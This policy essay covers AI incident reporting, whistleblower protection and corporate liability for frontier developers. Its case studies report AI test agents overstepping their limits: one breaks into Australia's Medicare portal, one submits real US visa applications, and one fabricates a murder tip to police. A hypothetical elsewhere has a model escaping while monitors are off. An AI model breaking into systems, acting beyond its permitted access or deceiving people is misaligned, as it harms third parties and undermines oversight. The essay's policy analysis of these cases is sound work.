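Trump can claim a democratic mandate for self-policing because voters elected him, but no legislature approved the Accord. Public opinion seems to have moved away from him. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular rule on frontier models.

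The EU's elected parliament and its member governments passed the AI Act, so the Commission has a clear mandate in Europe. Americans have no vote there, but they may feel the effects if a developer changes a model worldwide to satisfy the Commission. A US national law would come from a Congress they elect. But Trump could veto it, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

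Associated Press reported that lawmakers had not settled whether a federal law should override state ones, and they may not agree. A bipartisan House draft from June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Her approach seems better because a weak national law that cancelled California's could leave officials knowing less about developers than they do today.

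Senator Bernie Sanders thinks none of these approaches goes far enough. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The bill is less extreme than it sounds if the developers' own warnings about catastrophe are right. But it would bind only companies that US law can reach, and it would delay models that help defenders repair software.

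A national law that gives officials a narrow power to stop a model seems the best of these options, provided that they don't have to win a court case first. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for 72 hours on written evidence of imminent catastrophe, and then require a judge's approval for each further week. The order should also cover the developer's internal use of the model. Officials should give a few of the developer's executives a classified explanation, so that the people who have to fix the model know what is wrong with it. The secretary should also have to give up any investment in AI companies before taking office.

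## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

Officials can't use a power to stop a model if they don't know what it has done. In 2026 they usually learned of incidents from the developer, sometimes months late, and several victims had noticed nothing.

### From the first alert to the public

An alert goes first to an analyst, who decides whether it is real. The security team then works out what the model reached and whether it still has access. The general counsel decides which laws require a report. The chief executive hears about anything serious and informs the board or its safety committee. A cautious company may wait until all of them have finished before telling anyone outside.

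Everyone in the reporting chain has an understandable reason to wait. The analyst doesn't want to wake a manager over a false alarm, and the security team wants to know how the model got in before disclosing the breach. The lawyer knows that a plaintiff may use the first email as evidence, and the chief executive may be about to launch a product. Even if nobody is very slow, the delays add up. If five people take three days each, the victim waits 15 days.

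The developer gains most from a delay in reporting. It has time to fix the fault and prepare its answers, and it may escape publicity if nobody else finds out. Meanwhile, the victim's system remains open to further intrusions, and the logs that would show what happened may be lost.

Most of these steps can happen at the same time. The security team can warn the victim while the lawyer is still reading statutes. One named person should be accountable for sending the warning and shouldn't need approval from the chief executive or the board, though the board should be told early.

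### Five sets of deadlines

The table compares two state laws with three other rules. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of organisations in sectors such as energy, health and banking. The US securities rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, covers companies with publicly traded shares.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
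| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
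| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California's | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having facts that support a reasonable belief in it; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident that the model led to, directly or indirectly, or probably did | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
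| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause a covered organisation severe disruption or loss, or others considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National authority or incident response team | National law must allow at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for others |
| US securities rule | A cyber incident affecting the company's own systems that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public SEC filing | No fixed sum; depends on SEC enforcement |

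The state laws require developers to report very few kinds of incident. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If spies copied a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to tell California unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies these definitions. Under both laws, only developers with revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report.

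New York's deadline is much better than California's, both because it is 12 days shorter and because of when the clock starts. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators got her to accept 72 hours. They also won the wording in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) that starts the clock once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so its staff can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate.

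The EU code covers more kinds of harm. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the theft of weights is a serious cyber breach, and the developer must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. This report can have gaps if the developer says so. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Those that haven't signed must therefore still report, but they aren't bound by the code's timetable.

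NIS2 and the securities rule mostly place the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. If a model broke into a German hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but could do so only if it noticed the break-in. The securities rule also gives a company some control over its deadline, because the four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material. It has to decide "without unreasonable delay", but a large developer could reasonably conclude that its model breaking into a third party's small website doesn't matter to investors.

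None of the five rules clearly requires a developer to tell outsiders that its model has been inside their systems. Under NIS2, an organisation should notify its own customers where appropriate, and authorities may inform the public or require the organisation to do so, according to *NIS 2 Incident Notification* from Ireland's NCSC. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, the first due on 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York.

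### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different Australian health agency. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

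OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It sent the email at 2.42 am, Australian time, to an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency read it until the following afternoon.

The agency then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and switch the portal off. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

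OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. His explanation is believable, though four weeks is a long time to study a break-in that he himself described as "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI has promised to notify victims immediately in future and supports mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australia's government is considering a mandatory reporting law.

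The next table assumes that each clock started on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Report due | Would it have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 27 August | No: there was no death, injury or catastrophe, and no known deception of OpenAI that raised the risk of one |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | No: it wasn't yet in force, and its triggers are equally narrow |
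| EU code | 17 August | Doubtful: the model was unreleased, the victim was outside the EU, and the breach may not have been serious enough |
| NIS2 | 13 August for the early warning | No: it covers organisations providing services in the EU and incidents affecting those services |
| US securities rule | 18 August | No: OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and the portal wasn't its own system |

OpenAI would have missed every one of these dates, but it probably broke none of these rules. If the portal had belonged to an EU agency, the agency would have had to send the NIS2 early warning. The deadline would then have run from a later date than the table assumes, because the agency could hardly have been aware of the incident before its staff opened the email on 11 September.

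### The weeks before discovery

The email came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for the first 55 of those days. If so, even the 24-hour limit would have brought the report forward by only 28 days, to eight weeks after the agent got in.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. The week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for incidents, according to Information Age. At that rate, a 60-day search costs more than $30 million, and each incident it finds creates another duty to report. A company that keeps poor logs and never reads them avoids both the expense and the deadlines. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching and for telling more than 100 organisations what it found, although it started only after the attack on Hugging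 Face became public.

The EU code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to keep track of possible incidents and look for them in places such as police reports, news stories and social media. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a standard for doing it well.

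Legislators could add a separate deadline for checking test records, such as seven days for every test with internet access. Under that rule, OpenAI would have examined the Medicare run by 25 June, though a monitor might still have failed to recognise a break-in. Incident reports should also give the dates of the event, the first alert and the discovery. Officials could then see how long each developer takes to notice an incident and to report it.

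### The visa applications

The Super Intelligence Force dealt with its first case in October. A State Department official said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 applications for temporary US visas in August and another in May, through a public form on the department's website. The department hadn't processed any of them, and the model hadn't broken into its systems. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, dates the 19 applications to August 2025, but other accounts of the official's statement don't give the year. If PJ Media is right, those applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

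Anthropic told the department about the incidents on 8 October. It had detected them in late September, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on Axios. Anthropic tests its models on real and simulated websites. In one case it described, a model that couldn't use a practice version of a government form found the real one and submitted that instead.

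A similar case involving Philadelphia's police has clearer dates. During a test on 18 July, Claude invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website. A spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the test. The harm was small in both cases, and neither seems to trigger a report under any of the five rules. But if the filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent days looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

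The visa applications prompted the Force's leaders to warn all AI companies on 9 October about "delayed notification". They said reporting was a national security duty and not optional. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the agencies involved, and to make amends for any harm. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* pointed out that the statement named no penalty and no means of checking compliance. The statement also didn't define "delayed", so nine days might or might not count.

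### The planned federal system

The early-warning system that Emil Michael is designing for the Force should cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems, Stan reported. That is much broader than the list of incidents that must be reported under the state laws. Covering every jailbreak would be unmanageable, since users of popular chatbots try new ones all the time. The system will need a threshold, for instance covering only jailbreaks that reliably unlock a dangerous capability.

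The designers of a reporting system also have to decide what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven design choices, along with who submits the reports. It counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, so its definition would include the false murder tip. An agency that wants to learn from near misses needs many frank reports, and the threat of punishment discourages them.

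Since the 1970s NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation safety problems from pilots and others and removed the names. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI could protect companies that promptly report a near miss, but they could still be prosecuted for an actual break-in. It would work best if an agency with no power to punish developers received the reports.

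Trust between AI companies and government will be hard to establish. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies might target it selectively because of its views on AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. A company with that fear will probably have lawyers read every report before sending it, which takes time. A published form with a fixed deadline would help, because filling it in would reveal less about a company's attitude than volunteering an admission.

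### Reports from employees

If managers decide not to report an incident, employees may be the only other people who know about it. Developers haven't always made it easy for them to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. After the press reported the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

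SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

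Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must see the complaints at least once a quarter, except any complaint about themselves. That is too slow for urgent cases, because a complaint that managers were about to miss the 15-day deadline could reach the board more than two months after it had passed.

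SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected an OpenAI analyst who learned of the Medicare break-in on 12 August and wanted to warn Australia, because a foreign government isn't on the law's list of recipients and the breach created no obvious catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees and might have protected her if she had told an American agency that she suspected a computer crime. SB 53 also has no provisions on contractors, who run some of the riskiest tests.

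Employees may not know whether SB 53 covers their company, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers of such models. The number has presumably grown since, but employees shouldn't have to estimate how much computing power their company has used before they report to the attorney general.

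EU law protects more people. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Employees can go straight to a public authority, and they can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports about developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice adds little, because it mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. It is unclear how much EU law would help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

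A federal law could fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone dismissed for reporting could get their job back with double back pay, and a company couldn't use an employment contract to take these rights away. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors should introduce it again, because it would put very little burden on a careful developer.

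### The costs of speed

Fast reporting produces false alarms. If a developer has 200 suspicious alerts a month and 10 are real, reporting all of them within a day gives officials 19 false reports for every real one. Officials could read all 200 in 100 hours at half an hour each, which is tolerable, but investigating each one for two days would take 400 working days.

Under NIS2, an organisation can send an early warning before it knows the impact of an incident or even whether it is significant, as Luxembourg's regulator ILR explains. According to the directive's introduction, reporting shouldn't take staff away from dealing with the incident. A good early warning could be five lines long and take ten minutes to write. Officials should be able to close most warnings without a meeting, and they shouldn't penalise a company for one that turns out to be wrong.

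Lawyers worry that an early report will contain mistakes or read like a confession. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with regulators, but a victim's lawyer can still use the facts. Legislators could bar the early warning from use in court but leave the underlying logs available. This would remove most of the reason to wait without making it harder for a victim to prove her case.

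Caution is better justified when a report describes an unrepaired flaw, because publishing the details would help attackers. A leaked government database of such flaws would be worse. The US securities rule allows for this risk. A company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the attorney general can delay a filing that would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

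But this is a reason to keep the details from the public, not from the victim, who needs them immediately. OpenAI could have written privately to Services Australia on 12 August without publishing anything. If the agency had then acted as quickly as it did in September, it would have taken the portal offline by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

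## Legal liability of companies, directors, officers and officials

OpenAI apologised for the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, but Services Australia would find it hard to win damages from the company. A victim who sues for negligence in the United States has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused real damage. OpenAI said it had found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, so the agency's main loss was probably its staff's time. Many American courts also refuse to compensate plaintiffs for purely financial losses if they had no prior relationship with the defendant. A developer whose models break into many systems could therefore owe little in damages.

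If an AI system does cause serious damage, the developer and the adopter are likely to blame each other.

### Dividing the loss between developer and adopter

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally settle such disputes by putting the cost of an accident on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. This party, known as the least-cost avoider, then has a reason to prevent future accidents.

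Suppose 100 adopters use the same AI agent and together expect to lose $10 million a year from its mistakes. The developer could fix a weakness in the agent for $2 million, which would prevent $6 million of the losses. The adopters could install their own controls for $5 million, or $50,000 each, which would prevent $7 million. If the developer and all the adopters acted, they would prevent $9 million.

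| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Adopters | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million |
| Both | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |

The adopters' controls prevent more harm, but the developer's repair saves more after costs because the developer has to make it only once. If the developer must pay for the losses, it will spend $2 million to save $6 million without any regulator telling it to. If the adopters must pay, each will spend $50,000 to save $70,000. That makes sense for each adopter, but the total cost, including the remaining losses, is $2 million higher than with the repair. The adopters would be better off giving the developer $20,000 each to make the repair, but a hundred companies that have never dealt with one another may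 not manage to arrange that.

The result reverses when preventing the harm depends on something only the adopter knows. Suppose most of the losses are wrong payments. The Irish insurer knows that its small claims rarely exceed €500, so it can cap the agent's payments, and the other 99 adopters can set caps that suit their own businesses. If the caps cost $20,000 each and remove $8 million of the losses, the total cost falls to $4 million. Adding the developer's repair would raise it to $5 million, assuming the two together still removed $9 million. The developer couldn't set the caps itself because it doesn't know the normal size of a payment at each company.

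Economic studies tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The adopter's share of responsibility shrinks as a model becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge of it exceeds the adopter's. Both conditions apply to frontier agents, so developers should probably bear more of the losses than they would for ordinary software.

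*Operational Agency* (2026) would divide liability partly by knowledge. It would judge users by what they knew, or could have known, about a system's abilities and safeguards, and treat the developer as knowing about any risk the system had flagged, for example in its logs. This is a good rule for developers that ignore their systems' warnings. But, like a reporting deadline that starts only when a company discovers a problem, it rewards companies for keeping poor logs unless courts count missing records against them.

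### How the law divides it now

Legislators have begun to write such divisions into law. In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that divides fault between an automated system's developer and its adopter, according to how much each was to blame, when the system contributes to illegal discrimination in an important decision.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so a business whose servers a model had damaged would have to rely on other law.

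A company that uses an AI system usually can't avoid liability by blaming the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misinformed the passenger about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Developers and adopters can also share the cost by contract, but small adopters usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, which often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, an insurer that paid €300,000 a year for an AI agent and lost €3 million through the agent's faults would recover at most about a tenth of the loss.

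Juries further complicate the division of liability. In an experiment for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and judge two invented incidents each, such as a fake kidnapping by scammers who cloned a voice from a woman's TikTok videos. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

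The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the measure. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the victim may absorb the blame.

A small shift of blame to the victim can leave them with no damages, because a few American states award nothing to a victim who is even 1% at fault, and many others set the limit at 50% or 51%. Victims can also lose money when blame shifts to the user, because a scammer who has disappeared pays no damages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full damages from any one company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. The jurors in their study read short descriptions online and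 never discussed them with each other, so real juries might behave differently.

Lawsuits are less useful against catastrophes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability law suits many ordinary harms from AI, but considers it a weak way to govern the development of frontier models. One difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model could do $2 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $500 billion, the developer stands to lose at most a quarter of that amount in a lawsuit.

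*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes treating AI developers like the operators of nuclear plants, whom many countries hold liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and require to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect AI developers, but they would have to guess what price to charge because nobody has data on how often AI causes catastrophes.

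### The duty of oversight

When a company loses a lot of money, its shareholders may try to recover it from the directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they can sue on the company's behalf for breach of the directors' duty of oversight. The company keeps any money they win. If an AI model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can't use this duty to sue the developer's directors. The developer's shareholders also have nothing to recover if the break-in costs the developer nothing.

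The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of serious problems. Shareholders can win by showing that the directors never really tried to set one up, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it provided. Allen set a high standard for liability, which Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark* quotes as a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

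The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in 2006 and classed a breach as disloyalty. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but Delaware does not let a charter excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

Shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company hardly ever succeeded until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. According to the court's opinion, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell, a large producer, killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers did not have to tell it about bad test results. A lower court had dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight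 Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) explains. Blue Bell had complied with some food regulations, but the judges thought its directors still had to try to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

Even after the case, such claims were still possibly the hardest in corporate law to win a judgment on, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

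Boeing's shareholders got further than most who sue directors over poor oversight. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, they alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, let the suit go ahead. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

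The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in January 2023 that officers, the executives who run a company, owe a duty of oversight, as directors do (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*). The judge reasoned that a board can get timely information only through the officers who manage the company from day to day. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge found the accusation detailed enough for the claim to proceed, according to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*.

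An officer's duty normally covers her own area, so a security chief would have to watch for security problems and report them upwards. The Delaware Chancery Court accepted this principle in a suit brought by McDonald's shareholders. It dismissed the whole suit on 1 March 2023, however, because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was too compromised to decide for itself whether to sue (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

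### Ignoring an auditor under the Accord

In October 2026 Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, claimed that directors who ignored an auditor appointed under the Accord could be personally liable. An auditor would make such a case easier to bring, because shareholders usually struggle to prove what directors knew. Suppose an auditor warns a developer's board committee in writing in March that engineers often switch off the monitors on training runs at weekends. One Sunday in June a model escapes and damages a hospital's network, and the developer loses its largest customers. The shareholders would have a dated document showing that the directors had been warned.

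Shareholders would still have to show bad faith, and the failed suit against SolarWinds's directors suggests how difficult that is. Russian hackers hid malicious code in software updates that reached up to 18,000 of the company's customers, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value. Between October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. One committee heard a single briefing and never held a planned follow-up discussion. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years.

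In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the suit. He assumed the shareholders' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, but he counted the one briefing as an example of oversight and found no allegation that anyone had told the directors about the password. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal the following year.

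The shareholders had also relied on a New York Stock Exchange guide to cybersecurity. Glasscock replied that it wasn't "positive law", meaning a binding legal rule. Successful oversight claims have nearly always involved a company that broke such a rule, and he left open whether directors could be liable if the company hadn't broken one.

The Accord has the same weakness as the stock exchange's guide, because ignoring it would not in itself break any law. The National Law Review observed that the Accord also doesn't specify what a board committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem. But the Accord's audits can become binding indirectly under California's SB 53, because a large developer that wrote them into its safety framework would break state law by skipping them.

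A developer can also become liable by describing its promises falsely. A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) discusses the one Anthropic filed before its share sale. If a registration statement falsely said that an independent auditor checked the company's controls, and this mattered to investors, they could sue the directors personally. To avoid liability, the directors would have to prove that they had investigated reasonably and believed the claim. The investors wouldn't need to show bad faith, so this is a much more realistic threat than the duty of oversight. A false claim to customers could also interest the FTC, which is already investigating two of the signatories.

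Another difference between SolarWinds and a frontier developer helps Kupor's argument. Glasscock doubted that directors should be liable for a crime that outsiders committed against their company. In the hospital example, the intruder is the company's own model, which connects the harm more closely to the board. But computer crime laws generally require intent, and courts haven't decided whose intent counts when a model acts on its own.

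The directors' liability depends largely on what they did after March. If they agreed to keep the report quiet until after a launch, they could be personally liable, and would deserve to be. If they told the chief executive to fix the problem, accepted his assurance that he had, and never checked, a court would probably consider that carelessness, which their charter would excuse. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports, as National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* notes, so a favourable audit could protect a board even if the auditor was wrong.

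What Kupor describes could therefore happen, but the Accord only adds evidence and doesn't itself create a duty. Whether it could happen also depends on where the company is incorporated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets companies with publicly traded shares bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares. In a trillion-dollar company, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

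### Three technology chiefs

Governments have pursued security and technology chiefs more directly than shareholders have pursued boards. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in November 2016, when two hackers told the company that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified in that investigation ten days before. Nobody told the FTC about the new breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

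In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment to the hackers who had stolen Uber's data, but prosecutors never charged him.

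In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Tim Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's cybersecurity. Shareholders sued the directors in a separate case. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but kept one about a statement on the company's website, which described good security practices that staff had privately said the company lacked. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty, but he had been a defendant for two years.

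In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them then couldn't get into their accounts. TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company, which relied on dozens of other suppliers. Shortly before the move, the sister company wrote to say that it was ready, though much of its confidence rested on what its suppliers had promised to do. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, accepted the letter without making sure his staff had examined it properly. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

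Abarca's case should interest adopters of AI most. The regulator punished him for trusting a supplier too easily, even though he hid nothing and had not built anything himself. An executive at a British insurer or bank could be making the same mistake if they relied on the developer's system card when connecting an AI agent to the firm's payments system.

### The Senior Managers regime and NIS2

The regulator could fine Abarca under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the UK introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. After the financial crisis, British regulators had found it very hard to punish senior bankers, because responsibility was so widely shared that each could say somebody else had been in charge.

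The regime tries to settle this beforehand. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a statement of responsibilities describes what that manager is in charge of. The firm also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, to ensure that someone is responsible for every important activity. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that activity if she failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent or stop the breach. They consider what she knew or should have known, whether she delegated to suitable people and supervised them, and what she did when she learned of a problem. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it changed the law before the regime began, and regulators now have to prove that a manager did not take them.

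If AI developers were regulated like financial firms, one statement of responsibilities might make the chief executive responsible for releases, and another might make the security chief responsible for containing models during tests. A regulator would then know who approved GPT-6 Astra's release, which outsiders still don't know. The regime works only because financial firms need a licence and regulators can refuse to approve their managers. No country has a regulator with equivalent power over AI developers' executives.

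The evidence on the regime's effects is encouraging but limited. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the review had no comparison group. Regulators have fined very few people for failing to take reasonable steps, which could mean managers are now careful or the cases are hard to prove. In 2025 the government proposed halving the burden the regime places on firms.

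Evidence from nineteenth-century New England suggests that bankers behave differently when their own wealth is at risk. States there passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. A banker who married after the change therefore had less family wealth at risk if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is better evidence than a survey because whether a banker married before or after the change was close to accidental. The finding may apply less well to AI executives, since bankers in 1870 had no liability insurance and could judge a loan more easily than an executive today can judge a frontier model.

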